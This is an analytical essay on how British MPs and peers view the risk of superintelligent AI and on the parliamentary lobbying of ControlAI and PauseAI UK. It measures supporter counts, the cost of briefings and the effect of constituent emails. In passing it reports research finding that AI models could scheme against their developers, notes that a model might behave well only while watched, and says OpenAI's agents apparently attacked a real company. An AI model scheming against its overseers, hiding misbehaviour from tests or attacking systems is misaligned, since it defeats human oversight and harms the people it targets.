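Committee members hear far more evidence than most of their colleagues, so their reports show what some politicians think once they know the subject. The 13 peers on the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard from 41 expert witnesses and reviewed more than 900 pages of written submissions for *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, advised them.

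The peers defined existential risk as a global threat to human life and called concerns about it "exaggerated". They thought it "almost certain" that no such risk would materialise within three years and "highly likely" that none would within a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. They hoped the concerns would fade as people understood the technology better, but they wanted the government to keep watching.

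The first forecast runs until February 2027 and has held so far, but nearly everyone who fears extinction from AI would have made the same one. The second is less reassuring than it sounds if "highly likely" means what it does to British intelligence analysts, a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. That would leave a 10% to 20% chance of disaster within ten years, about as high as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic estimated in 2026. The committee probably had a much smaller chance in mind, since it called the concerns exaggerated. But politicians who agree that a disaster is unlikely can still disagree completely about how much to do to prevent it.

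The peers took smaller disasters more seriously. They thought a catastrophe that killed more than 1,000 people in Britain and cost tens of billions was unlikely within three years, but would not rule it out, and they pointed out that there were no agreed warning signs. They wanted compulsory safety tests for high-risk models and thought relying on a few companies' voluntary commitments was naive. Quoting only the word "exaggerated" would therefore misrepresent their view. When the Lords debated the report, one peer praised it and said he was "deeply worried" about the speed of development, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*.

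Later committees have paid more attention to the largest dangers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from Roman Yampolskiy, an American computer scientist who has written a book on superintelligence. The chair introduced him by quoting Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could supersede humans, and said the committee wondered what this would mean for the human race. By late 2026, that committee and the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had both called for new AI safety laws.

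Some MPs and peers surely learned a great deal between 2024 and 2026, but the later reports may differ for other reasons too. Different people wrote them, and Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, was by then sponsoring a bill to ban superintelligence. AI had also become far more capable, and OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company, so the peers of 2024 might have reached a different conclusion if they had held their inquiry two years later. The reports don't show what the hundreds of MPs and peers outside these committees understand.

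### Why lawmakers don't learn more or speak out

García Martínez considers lack of capacity the main obstacle. Parliamentary staff often told her they would like to know more about AI but had no time. YouGov's 2025 poll shows what they are busy with. It asked MPs which training new MPs would value most before their election, from a list that didn't include science and technology. Of the MPs polled, 76% chose running an office and dealing with constituents' problems, and 62% chose finding their way through policymaking.

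MPs can't easily delegate the subject either. They typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituency cases. Members of the devolved legislatures usually have two to four, and some peers have none. Parliament's libraries partly make up for this. The House of Lords Library's December 2025 briefing covers most of the basic argument, but somebody first has to think the subject is worth looking up. Several lawmakers and staff told García Martínez that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that they had found it refreshing to hear about the risks.

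Fear of ridicule is harder to measure because few people admit to it. When ControlAI first showed its campaign statement to MPs and their staff, the MPs and staff warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez says the first supporters were the hardest to win, and thinks taking a public position felt riskier to them than to those who followed. Others joined more readily once 40 to 50 had signed, and Fortune reported that the campaign had the support of more than 125 lawmakers by July 2026. Fear of looking foolish would produce this pattern, since the hundredth person to sign attracts less attention than the first. But AI was also improving quickly during this period and sexual deepfakes had become a political issue, so the later supporters may have found the argument more convincing.

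Constituents give MPs little reason to overcome these obstacles. García Martínez compares superintelligence with a bus service so poor that people can't get to work. They will probably complain to their MP, who can take it up with the council or the bus company, but nobody can yet complain of being harmed by superintelligence. She says emails sent through ControlAI's website made the issue more prominent for MPs, which suggests that few MPs had heard about it from constituents before. It is not known how many letters MPs get about superintelligence compared with, say, housing.

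There is even less evidence about party discipline. Ministers have to support government policy or resign, and backbenchers who rebel can damage their chances of promotion. García Martínez found that a lawmaker's background, such as a degree in computer science or work on related legislation, affected her meetings more than party did. But private meetings don't test party loyalty, because lawmakers don't have to vote or speak against their leaders in them. Labour MPs could support ControlAI's statement with little conflict, because it asked the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. Calling for a ban on superintelligence goes further than government policy, so it probably carries more risk for an ambitious Labour MP. Crossbench peers, who belong to no party, have the most freedom.

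The hope of economic growth seems to influence ministers more than it does ordinary MPs. Only 14% of the MPs in the 2023 survey put innovation and growth ahead of safety, but that answer was easy to give because they were not asked to turn down a specific investment, such as a data centre in their constituency. Ministers have to make such choices, and the Labour government that took office in 2024 promised growth above all. In a comment below her 2025 post, García Martínez wrote that ministers were focused on growth and public services and that loss of control was not central to what they said about AI. The Lords committee had urged the previous government in the same direction, warning that Britain would fall behind its competitors if it stayed too focused on safety.

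Finally, some of those who accept the danger don't see what they could do about it. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to point out that he or she could "go home very aware and still not know what to do". Others told her that governments had failed even to get videos of suicides off the internet, so they had little chance of controlling something as powerful as AI. Such people need to hear about a measure that might work and that a single MP or peer could help bring about, rather than more arguments that AI is dangerous.

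### Unaware, unconvinced or silent

An MP who never mentions superintelligence may know nothing about it, may have considered the argument and rejected it, or may believe it and prefer to keep quiet. About a third of the lawmakers García Martínez had briefed by May 2025 supported the campaign. The rest had heard the argument too, and some may have agreed with it but disliked the wording of the campaign's statement, or may never sign such statements.

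Some of the objections she heard came from people who had followed the argument. One was that heads of technology companies exaggerate the danger to attract investment. That is a reasonable suspicion about Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, but it doesn't explain why Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, or why employees risked losing valuable shares to speak out. Another parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. But a board can only stop what it knows about, and OpenAI took a week to establish that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

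Ministers had heard the argument by 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that year that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, wrote in a parliamentary answer in December that people should take the possibility of superintelligence seriously, though there was much debate and uncertainty about it. Officials usually draft such answers, so this one is weak evidence of how well Narayan himself understood the subject. Still, ignorance is a poor explanation for the government's failure to introduce an AI bill.

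Other politicians fit none of these descriptions neatly. The Conservative MP Ben Spencer shared part of the concern about existential risk but did not make it his priority. In a Commons debate on AI safety a week after Narayan's answer, he acknowledged that colleagues had spoken about the risk. He said that AI must never be "the principal", meaning that people should stay in charge of it, but he also spoke at length about its benefits for public services and called its role in defence perhaps the most pressing issue, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025).

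A survey could separate these groups by asking MPs whether they have heard the argument that people could lose control of superintelligent AI, then asking them to explain it in a sentence and say how likely they think such a loss of control is. With 100 MPs, the margin of error would be about 9 points, too wide to follow small changes but enough to show whether most MPs had never heard the argument or had heard it and disagreed. The answer would matter to campaigners because a 45-minute briefing can help somebody who thinks engineers program AI line by line, but is unlikely to change the mind of a peer who has already listened to 41 experts. New evidence about what AI systems do might persuade that peer.

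## Briefing lawmakers one by one

ControlAI's staff ask lawmakers for a meeting, spend about 45 minutes explaining why superintelligence could be dangerous, and then ask them to support a public statement. By May 2026 the group had 125 supporters in Westminster and the devolved legislatures, although only about three of its staff worked on briefing British lawmakers. The value of this support depends on how many supporters the briefings persuaded, what the supporters believe and what they do next.

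### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI describes the strategy behind the briefings in *The Direct Institutional Plan*. The first step is to design policies that would stop companies from developing superintelligence. These policies include bans on deliberately building it and on dangerous abilities such as automated AI research, as well as licences for advanced AI development. The second step is to inform everyone with a role in the democratic process, from MPs and civil servants to journalists, and persuade them to take a position on the policies. ControlAI hopes that countries will adopt the policies at home and then agree on a treaty.

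In *Designing the DIP*, ControlAI argues that a good plan would solve the whole problem if it succeeded, be public, work better with more people and money, and go through democratic institutions. It thinks rival approaches do not meet these criteria. METR, for example, could detect dangerous behaviour in an AI system, but the company that built the system could ignore the finding. Open Philanthropy, an American funder of AI safety work, helped place people it trusted in AI companies and government, which ControlAI considers undemocratic.

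The criticism of METR is fair, but ControlAI also leaves the hardest step, negotiating and enforcing an international ban, to others. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour accept in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that a single non-profit cannot do either. Unlike METR, ControlAI does at least ask governments to do so. Its briefings also depend on the kind of research it criticises. García Martínez, for example, tells lawmakers about an experiment in which Apollo Research, another testing organisation, found that AI models could scheme against their developers.

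The plan assumes that ignorance is the main obstacle. Miotti and his co-authors write that often "all it takes to bring someone on board is a single honest conversation". But by ControlAI's own figures, about half of the British lawmakers it briefed did not later support the statement.

### From the first email to the request

Contacting only parliamentarians with a known interest in AI was slow. When García Martínez wrote to others without an introduction, more of them agreed to meet her than she had expected. She advises campaigners not to treat silence as a refusal, since lawmakers get so many emails that a reply often depends on whether the message is near the top of the inbox at the right moment. She kept writing, and says nobody was angry and some people thanked her. At the end of a meeting, she tries to ask which colleagues might be interested. She has also got meetings by greeting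 people by name in the lobby.

Before each meeting, García Martínez looks up the person's party, role and other campaigns, and what they have said about AI in Hansard, the official record of debates. Two of ControlAI's staff usually attend. Once, an MP offered them coffee although the queue was long and the meeting was already late. García Martínez declined, but her colleague accepted and told her afterwards that people who rush through their talking points seem to want only a sale. In her second account, she recommends having the coffee.

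She first shows lawmakers the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and lets them read the names of the scientists and company heads who signed it. "Oh, there's even Bill Gates," some say. She then asks what could be worrying these people, which leads to the explanation of how developers make AI. If she opened by saying that AI could cause human extinction, lawmakers would immediately ask how, and would not yet know enough about AI to follow the answer.

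In short, she says, AI is "grown, not built". She cites a guess by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that people understood perhaps 3% of how AI systems work, to show how little even developers can tell from inspecting a model. She then explains that companies are building agents that act by themselves as well as tools that people use. She brings up scheming only after this groundwork, without which it would sound far-fetched.

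She also compares AI with other dangerous technologies. Engineers have to show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, drug companies have to run trials, and regulators have to certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. If AI is similarly dangerous, its developers should also have to prove it is safe. She says anyone who rejects this conclusion must argue either that the other industries' rules are too strict or that AI is different. In practice, the comparison can shift the conversation away from AI and onto topics like bridges.

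Engineers know roughly what load a bridge will carry, but nobody knows how to test an AI system that might behave well only while people are watching. This difference could justify stricter rules for AI, but it also makes the comparison less useful as a guide to what those rules should be. A new bridge or drug can be used once it passes safety tests, so the comparison is a better argument for making such tests compulsory for AI than for banning superintelligence.

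García Martínez also brings newspaper articles, which lawmakers often ask to keep, and results from ControlAI's YouGov poll. Both help show that the public cares. She leaves out much of the technical detail, because a lawmaker who supports the campaign has to be able to explain the reasons to constituents and colleagues. About 80% of the pitch stays the same between meetings, and she uses the rest to try new examples.

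When somebody objects vaguely, she asks questions until they state the belief behind the objection. She asked the parliamentarian who trusted company boards to stop dangerous systems whether boards always prevent harm. To those who think AI, like social media, is already beyond control, she replies that this is a reason to act before companies release something nobody can take back.

These briefings mostly present one side. The 2023 list of names is good evidence that eminent people take the danger seriously, but it leaves out the experts who don't. The 2024 Lords committee heard more of both sides and called the concern exaggerated. Some lawmakers who agree with García Martínez after 45 minutes might change their minds if they spent as long with a sceptic.

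### What 140 briefings taught ControlAI

García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staff alone. After the complaint that awareness by itself was no use, she began telling lawmakers earlier in the conversation what they could do about the problem.

She gives every party the same message. Lawmakers talk to one another, so a campaigner who told Conservatives one thing and Labour another would soon lose the trust of both. She also recommends admitting uncertainty, since people try to influence lawmakers all day and confidence makes little impression on them.

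She advises campaigners to decide before negotiating which parts of a policy are essential. She compares this to constructing a building, where it would be foolish to lose the permit over a windowsill. For example, someone who wants a price on carbon could accept either a tax or tradable permits if both would work.

Her most disputable lesson is that campaigners should need a lot of evidence before changing a central message in response to criticism. Her evidence is that more than 100 people signed the statement despite early warnings about the word "extinction". She may be right, but campaigners who ignored similar advice and failed are less likely to have published accounts of it. A safer approach would be to test two versions of a message on similar groups of lawmakers and compare the results.

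Some of her success could be due to personal skill that other campaigners might not have. But ControlAI's experience in Canada is evidence that the method also works for others. According to Miotti and colleagues, one staff member there with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year.

### What the supporters signed

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has four sentences. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They praise specialised AI for its benefits to growth, innovation and public services. Their central claim is that "superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." Finally, they call on Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

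A person could sign this statement while thinking extinction very unlikely. The first sentence reports what other people have said, and the central claim mentions neither extinction nor loss of control. A signatory might be thinking of a hostile state that gets superintelligence first. The statement also doesn't call for a ban. ControlAI describes its supporters as recognising the extinction risk, and most of those it had briefed will have understood that this was the point, but signing the statement doesn't commit them to that view.

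### Who the supporters are

More than 20 parliamentarians supported the campaign in its first three months. *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 9 December 2025 that the total had passed 100. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza), an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, put it at 125 as of 5 May 2026. The latest published figure appears to be "more than 125", given on 30 July 2026 in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026).

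Ninety-three of the 125 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. A copy of ControlAI's list from the same month names 120 people: 44 MPs, 44 peers, 16 members of the Scottish Parliament, nine of the Welsh Senedd and seven of the Northern Ireland Assembly. The list may have been slightly out of date, because Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May 2026 and some of their 25 members on it may have left office.

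The 44 MPs are about 7% of the House of Commons. They come from many parties, but support is very uneven between them. The table groups the MPs by the party they were elected for in 2024.

| Party | Supporters | MPs elected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 |
| Green | 4 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |
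| SDLP and Alliance (Northern Ireland) | 2 | 3 |
| All others | 0 | 26 |

Fifteen of the 20 MPs elected for the SNP, the Greens, Plaid Cymru, the SDLP and Alliance supported the statement, compared with 29 of the 604 from the three largest parties, or about 5%. ControlAI had therefore won over a much smaller share of MPs in the parties with enough MPs to pass a law. Members of a small party may find it easier to sign because they have no ministerial career to protect, and in a group of four a colleague's example has a strong influence.

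Some of ControlAI's supporters signed without first being briefed. lgonza reports more than 160 meetings and a success rate of about 48.5%, which excludes politicians who signed without a meeting or before it started. If there were 160 meetings and all of them counted towards the rate, about 78 people signed after a briefing (160 × 0.485) and the other 47 or so, more than a third of the total, signed some other way. Emails from constituents directly produced perhaps five to ten supporters. Existing supporters also introduced colleagues, and some people ControlAI had not contacted got involved after hearing others speak.

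The success rate seems to have risen. By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians, and one in three, or about 23, had supported the campaign. If the campaign had about 78 supporters a year later, the next 90 meetings added about 55, a rate of roughly 60%. The estimate is rough because some of those briefed early may have signed late. A better pitch and a longer list of supporters could have helped, as could the introductions, because people tend to recommend colleagues who are likely to be sympathetic.

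ControlAI gained supporters more slowly after it passed 100, however. It gained about 80 in the ten months or so before that, or eight a month, and about 25 in the next five months, or five a month. In February 2026 García Martínez wrote that the message was spreading at an increasing pace, which may have been true of speeches and debates but wasn't true of signatures. Some of the most persuadable lawmakers had probably signed already, and the staff were spending more time on legislation.

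ControlAI says that it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians in Britain, as well as the prime minister's office. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) gives a total of 279 lawmakers by March 2026, but that figure includes other countries.

### The assessment of cost and effect

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that its work with lawmakers was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. Their assessment is not independent. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found. Their data came from ControlAI's publications and staff, and ControlAI commented on a draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism.

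The table uses their figures for ControlAI and three of the other campaigns. Zero Hour wants a new law on climate and nature, the People's Pledge wanted a referendum on EU membership, and the Big Ask, by Friends of the Earth, led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. The last column shows the yearly number of supporters per staff member who worked on Parliament.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | Supporters per year | Parliamentary staff | Per staff member per year |
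|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | About 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs, 54 peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

ControlAI's lead in this comparison is less certain than the assessment suggests. Zero Hour may have been more efficient, because it won 45 supporters per staff member per year if only one of its staff worked on Parliament. ControlAI's rate also depends on the starting date. lgonza counts from December 2024, but García Martínez says ControlAI was already asking parliamentarians for support in September. Counting from September lowers the rate to 75 supporters a year, or 25 per staff member.

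Counting only MPs, who matter most for passing a law, makes a larger difference. ControlAI had the support of about 46 MPs after 16 months, and Zero Hour had 192 after five and a half years. Both work out to about 35 a year, while the People's Pledge won 87 in one year. On the other hand, ControlAI was asking lawmakers to support a much less familiar cause. Parliament had already passed the Climate Change Act when Zero Hour began, and YouGov had found 61% support for a referendum before the People's Pledge began.

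The assessment includes estimates of staff time but not of cost. Three people working for 16 months make four person-years, or about seven working days per supporter. If each person cost £70,000 a year in salary and overheads, which is an invented figure, each supporter would cost about £2,200. ControlAI had between nine and 15 staff, and some of their publicity work will have helped the briefings. Counting 12 people instead of three would raise the cost per supporter to about £9,000, but that is too high because some of them worked on other countries.

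Either price would be low for a campaign that changed the law. But lgonza concludes that more funding for ControlAI's briefings is likely to be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. A low price per signature isn't enough to support that conclusion, which also requires estimates of how much each signature raises the chance of a law and how much the law would reduce the risk. The assessment contains neither estimate, though lgonza concedes that many campaigns win support but stall before changing policy.

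It is also unclear how many of the supporters would have spoken out anyway. lgonza calls this hard to assess but considers ControlAI the main cause, because lawmakers in no other country had publicly acknowledged the danger so strongly. But Britain also differed from other countries in ways unrelated to ControlAI. It had hosted the first AI safety summit and set up AISI, and its governing party had promised binding regulation.

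The assessment also says that ControlAI began without any existing public feeling on the issue. Yet in ControlAI's own poll of October 2023, most Britons already wanted public policy to prevent superintelligent AI. Few of them may have cared strongly, but the lawmakers who signed in 2025 were not going against public opinion. They would not have signed the statement if nobody had asked them to, though ControlAI may not have caused the concern behind some of the signatures.

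ControlAI could test its effect on MPs it has not yet contacted. It could choose 250 of 500 at random, invite them to a briefing, and search Hansard for speeches about superintelligence six months later, before inviting the rest. If 8% of the invited group and 2% of the others had spoken about it, the six-point difference would exceed the margin of error of about four points. The test would cost little, but some MPs in the second group might hear about the briefings from colleagues, which would make the measured effect too small.

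Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI also estimate that a yearly budget of $50 million would give the organisation about a 10% chance of securing an international ban on superintelligence, and that $500 million would raise this to about 30%. They say in a footnote that the figures come mostly from gut feeling. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* complained that they give no reason for choosing 30% over 3% or 0.3%.

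The footnote also lists six hurdles. ControlAI would have to keep a good working culture as it grew. Its estimates of what money buys would have to hold. It would have to prove the approach on a large scale and keep raising money. The issue would then have to become one of the ten most important to the public in the United States and two or three other major countries. Governments would have to act on a correct understanding of the danger. Finally, the major powers would have to join the ban, or the countries that did join would have to be strong enough to deter the rest.

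If the hurdles were independent, ControlAI would need about a 68% chance of clearing each one to have a 10% chance of clearing all six (0.68⁶ ≈ 0.10). With a 50% chance at each, the chance of clearing all six would be 1.6%. Success at one hurdle would make others easier, so the true figure could be higher. But 68% seems generous for the fourth and sixth hurdles. Only 3% of the British public named AI or technology as an important issue in August 2026.

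### Whether a signature shows conviction

The success rate is some evidence that supporters believed what they signed. Parliamentarians are generally polite to visitors, and if they signed only out of politeness, far more than half should have signed. Signing also carries some risk of ridicule. But supporters only had to sign a four-sentence statement, and ControlAI did not ask them to vote against their party.

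Miotti and colleagues unintentionally give a reason to doubt that a politician's signature shows much concern. They complain that AI experts who signed the 2023 statement and then said little more don't impress politicians, who expect anyone sincerely afraid of extinction to keep talking about it. By the same standard, a politician who signs ControlAI's statement and never mentions the subject again is not very worried either.

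As its second measure, ControlAI tracks what supporters do later by counting the speeches, articles and interviews in which lawmakers it has personally briefed mention AI extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. The total for Britain was 21 when ControlAI had 120 supporters. Even if each of the 21 came from a different supporter, more than four in five supporters had made none. Some may have raised the matter privately with ministers, and others may not have had an opportunity to speak.

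A few supporters have been especially active. Alex Sobel proposed an amendment on emergency shutdown powers and introduced the bill to prohibit superintelligence. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, called for an international moratorium in a February 2026 article, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He argued that even the great military powers would endanger themselves by racing to build superintelligence, because they could lose control of their own weapons systems.

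Active supporters do not all want the same thing. Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP who promotes the campaign, told Ahmed that AI companies were racing towards a possible threat to humanity's existence. She also regretted that Britain was falling behind in AI development. For her, success would mean serious investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails, much of which a minister could give her without banning anything.

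In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The letter asked for much more than the original statement did, so it is the best evidence that signing a statement can lead to further support. But even if all the signatories were among the 93 Westminster supporters of May 2026, about 20 of those supporters did not sign the letter. AI agents had attacked real companies over the summer, so ControlAI's earlier briefings were probably not the only reason lawmakers signed.

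Miotti and colleagues have a reasonable reply to the complaint that signing requires little of lawmakers. They think each public supporter makes it easier for the next lawmaker to take the subject seriously, and the total gives staff a figure they can try to raise and can't easily deceive themselves about. They added a tougher measure once the signature count was going well. Their argument justifies collecting signatures as a first step, though the total becomes less informative once the lawmakers who are easiest to persuade have signed.

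### Why ministers are harder to win over

There is little evidence on whether individual briefings work with ministers, because ControlAI has hardly met any. lgonza found at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and industry or its allies from October 2024 to December 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings at DSIT, more than the 28 for all organisations outside the industry. These figures don't show that ministers turned ControlAI away, because it was concentrating on backbenchers. lgonza also notes that a meeting is not proof of undue influence.

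ControlAI got further with the prime minister's office, which it briefed and presented with a full draft bill, but no government bill followed. When the MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in September 2026, the government said that a ban on superintelligence was not the right approach.

Many backbenchers have never heard the argument before and have no official adviser on the subject, while a minister responsible for AI can consult AISI, whose directors sent Burnham their own warning. Ministers also have to consider investment, relations with Washington and what other countries would do, and telling them that famous scientists are worried does not address these concerns. To persuade a minister, ControlAI would need to show that its policy could work even if America and China refused to join at first.

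One critic of ControlAI's plan based the objection on the distinction between ["mistake theory" and "conflict theory"]. Mistake theorists blame bad policy on ignorance, which information can cure, while conflict theorists blame it on conflicting interests. Miotti and colleagues argue that interests hardly conflict here, because almost nobody wants to die and extinction would kill rich and poor alike. Only people who already think extinction is likely will find this convincing. A minister who puts the chance at one in a thousand may still weigh it against jobs and growth, and a company that expects to control its own system has a strong interest in building it first.

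Miotti and his co-authors don't expect briefings alone to persuade a government. They plan more meetings with the executive if they can raise the money, but they think governments seldom take bold positions on their own and mostly respond to pressure from the people around them. That pressure has to come from many places at once, including voters and the press, or ministers will dismiss it as the concern of a small faction.

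## Letters from constituents, protest and the press

Campaigners against superintelligence also try to reach MPs through voters, street protests and the news. By May 2026, ControlAI's British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails about the danger. PauseAI UK, a protest group that wants a worldwide pause in advanced AI development, had co-organised a march of about 300 people. The emails seem to have won a few supporters in Parliament, but there is little evidence of what the marches and publicity achieved there.

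### Who reads an MP's post

Staff usually deal with constituents' emails, and in some offices they also draft the replies. Nobody collects email figures for all 650 MPs' offices, and the numbers MPs give vary widely. Mike Reader, MP for Northampton South, gets more than 500 emails a week, according to PoliticsHome's *I use artificial intelligence as an MP*. His Labour colleague Terry Jermy says most MPs get well over 200 a day, compared with 12 to 15 letters a week in the 1950s and 1960s.

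MPs tend to receive more messages about policy and campaigns than casework (requests for help with personal problems), but their staff generally handle casework first, as Lilly explains in *Casework Crisis*. An email about superintelligence therefore waits behind one from somebody about to lose their home. Some MPs will write an individual answer to a specific question but not to a mass email.

A letter can give an MP something to use in Parliament. Tim Loughton, a former Conservative MP, told constituents that personal examples let him make a stronger case there. MPs can also forward letters to ministers. *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose* (Watts, 2026) reports that the government received 181,927 pieces of correspondence from MPs and peers in 2025, much of it prompted by members of the public.

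### Why copied letters count for less

In a 2017 survey by nfpSynergy, a research company that works with charities, 41% of MPs called email campaigns an effective way for charities to influence their work, and a third said such campaigns were likely to make them act. One Conservative MP complained that emails were too easy to send to show how much the sender cared about the subject. Offices tend to treat identical messages as a single item, according to nfpSynergy's *What Makes a Good Parliamentary Campaign Email?* A personal letter needs its own answer, so somebody has to think about what it says.

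Some MPs doubt that campaign emails come from real people. *Why mass email campaigns are failing* (Younis, 2018) quotes a campaigner who met Conservative backbenchers in 2016 and found that most believed robots generated a large part of charity emails. Chatbots have made the problem worse because they can easily write many different letters, so varied wording no longer proves that anyone made an effort. Constituents can still prove they made an effort by visiting their MP's local surgery.

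Best for Britain, a group that runs email campaigns, argues that MPs notice how many emails they get on a subject even when they don't reply. The group has an interest in saying so, but MPs also told nfpSynergy in 2021 that a high volume of emails could show local support for a cause. MPs can judge how many people care about an issue from the number of emails, and how much one person cares from a personal letter.

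### What research on MPs has found

Most experiments have tested whether MPs reply to constituents, which is easier to measure than whether they change their minds. In *A Field Experiment on the Effects of Ethnicity and Socioeconomic Status* (2019), Habel and Birch emailed MPs to test whether the sender's ethnicity and class affected the response, and 91% of the emails got a reply.

For *When Legislators Do Not Differentiate* (2026), Bischof and colleagues recruited students to write to their own MPs in 2018 and 2019 about policies such as Brexit and student finance. Only 46% of the MPs sent a substantive answer, although 63% sent a holding reply, according to The House's *The Professor Will See You Now* (2026). MPs were no more likely to answer people who agreed with them, and having a marginal seat made no difference. A campaigner is therefore about as likely to get an answer from an MP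 who opposes regulation as from one who supports it.

Such research is hard to do. Campbell and Bolet (2021), in *Measuring MPs' Responsiveness*, describe the row over an experiment in late 2020, in which researchers emailed every MP about the economic effects of Covid. When the MPs learned it was an experiment, 161 withdrew their data.

Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan found in *Dyadic Representation in a Westminster System* that what MPs do in Parliament follows their constituents' views to a moderate degree, even after allowing for party. But voters rarely punish an MP over a single issue. People who disagreed with their MP about Brexit were only three percentage points less likely to vote for them, according to *Members of Parliament Are Minimally Accountable for Their Issue Stances*. Brexit dominated politics at the time, so an MP who ignored letters about superintelligence would probably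 lose even fewer votes. Letters are more likely to work by telling MPs something new than by making them worry about the next election.

### ControlAI's letter-writing tools

ControlAI's *Mail your MP* asks people for their postcode, generates a letter and posts it to their MP. Paper letters face less competition for an MP's attention than emails do. *Parliamentary Estate* (McLoughlin, 2026) reports that Parliament received 828,242 items of post in 2025, about a quarter of them for the Lords. The rest averages about 18 items a week for each MP. However, because senders only have to enter a postcode, the letter is weak evidence that they care about the issue.

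ControlAI's mailing list has over 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain. British subscribers sent about 10,000 emails. If all of these had gone to MPs, each MP would have received about 15 on average, which is as many as an office that gets 500 emails a week receives in half a morning. In Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, or about 300 per MP.

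lgonza attributes five to ten signatures to ControlAI's emails, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent. The estimate isn't based on a comparison with lawmakers who received no emails, so some signatories might have signed anyway. It also leaves out lawmakers who agreed to a briefing because constituents wrote to them. Andrea gives a much larger total for messages sent, more than 160,000 from over 30,000 people, but it covers both Britain and the United States.

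ControlAI could probably get more of its subscribers to write to their MPs. In 2019, the People's Vote campaign for a second Brexit referendum divided 119,362 supporters at random into five groups and emailed four of them. Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, in *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, found that 3.4% of those emailed wrote to their MP, compared with 0.1% of the others. If ControlAI's 50,000 British subscribers responded at the same rate, one email would produce about 1,700 messages, or two or three per MP. That rate may be optimistic for superintelligence, because People's Vote supporters had a dispute in Parliament to influence.

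Those messages would also compete with better-known causes. mySociety's *New report* (2025) analysed 5,400 messages sent through its website WriteToThem that summer. Gaza, climate policy and digital ID were among the main campaign subjects. Campaign messages came disproportionately from less deprived areas, so an MP for a poor constituency may hear little about superintelligence even if many constituents worry about it.

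### The open letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI UK has had more success with a narrower request. On 29 August 2025 it published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, addressed to the head of Google DeepMind and signed by 63 parliamentarians. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Google had promised to be open about safety testing, including any role governments played. But it released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and the short document that followed a month later gave no detail about outside testers.

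The letter made three demands:

- Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, even if the company calls it experimental.
- It should set a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models.
- It should say which governments and independent organisations test each model, and when.

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had checked Gemini 2.5. But according to Miller (2026), in *One year of PauseAI UK*, the TIME article that broke the story established that AISI did not have access before the release. The company's reply could still be true if AISI tested the model afterwards, though testing it then can't prevent the release of a dangerous model.

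Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, points out that Google gave AISI access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. The letter may have helped, but Google could have planned this anyway. Early access also wasn't one of the three demands, which were about what the company tells the public.

Volunteers had emailed their own MPs to ask them to sign the letter. This is some evidence that emails from constituents work when the request is small and specific, though PauseAI UK doesn't say how many emails it took. Of the 63 signatories, 22 sat in the Lords, 27 sat in the devolved legislatures and 14 were MPs. The MPs included all eight Green and Plaid Cymru MPs who support ControlAI's statement, so the two campaigns are partly recruiting the same people. The letter cited estimates of a 10% or greater chance of extinction, but its only request was for openness, so an MP could sign it without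 wanting a pause.

### Marches

PauseAI UK's largest protest before spring 2025 drew fewer than 50 people. On 28 February 2026, the group marched with other groups from OpenAI's London office, through King's Cross, to the offices of Google and Meta. The marchers wanted the heads of leading AI companies to publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international rules, according to PauseAI (2026).

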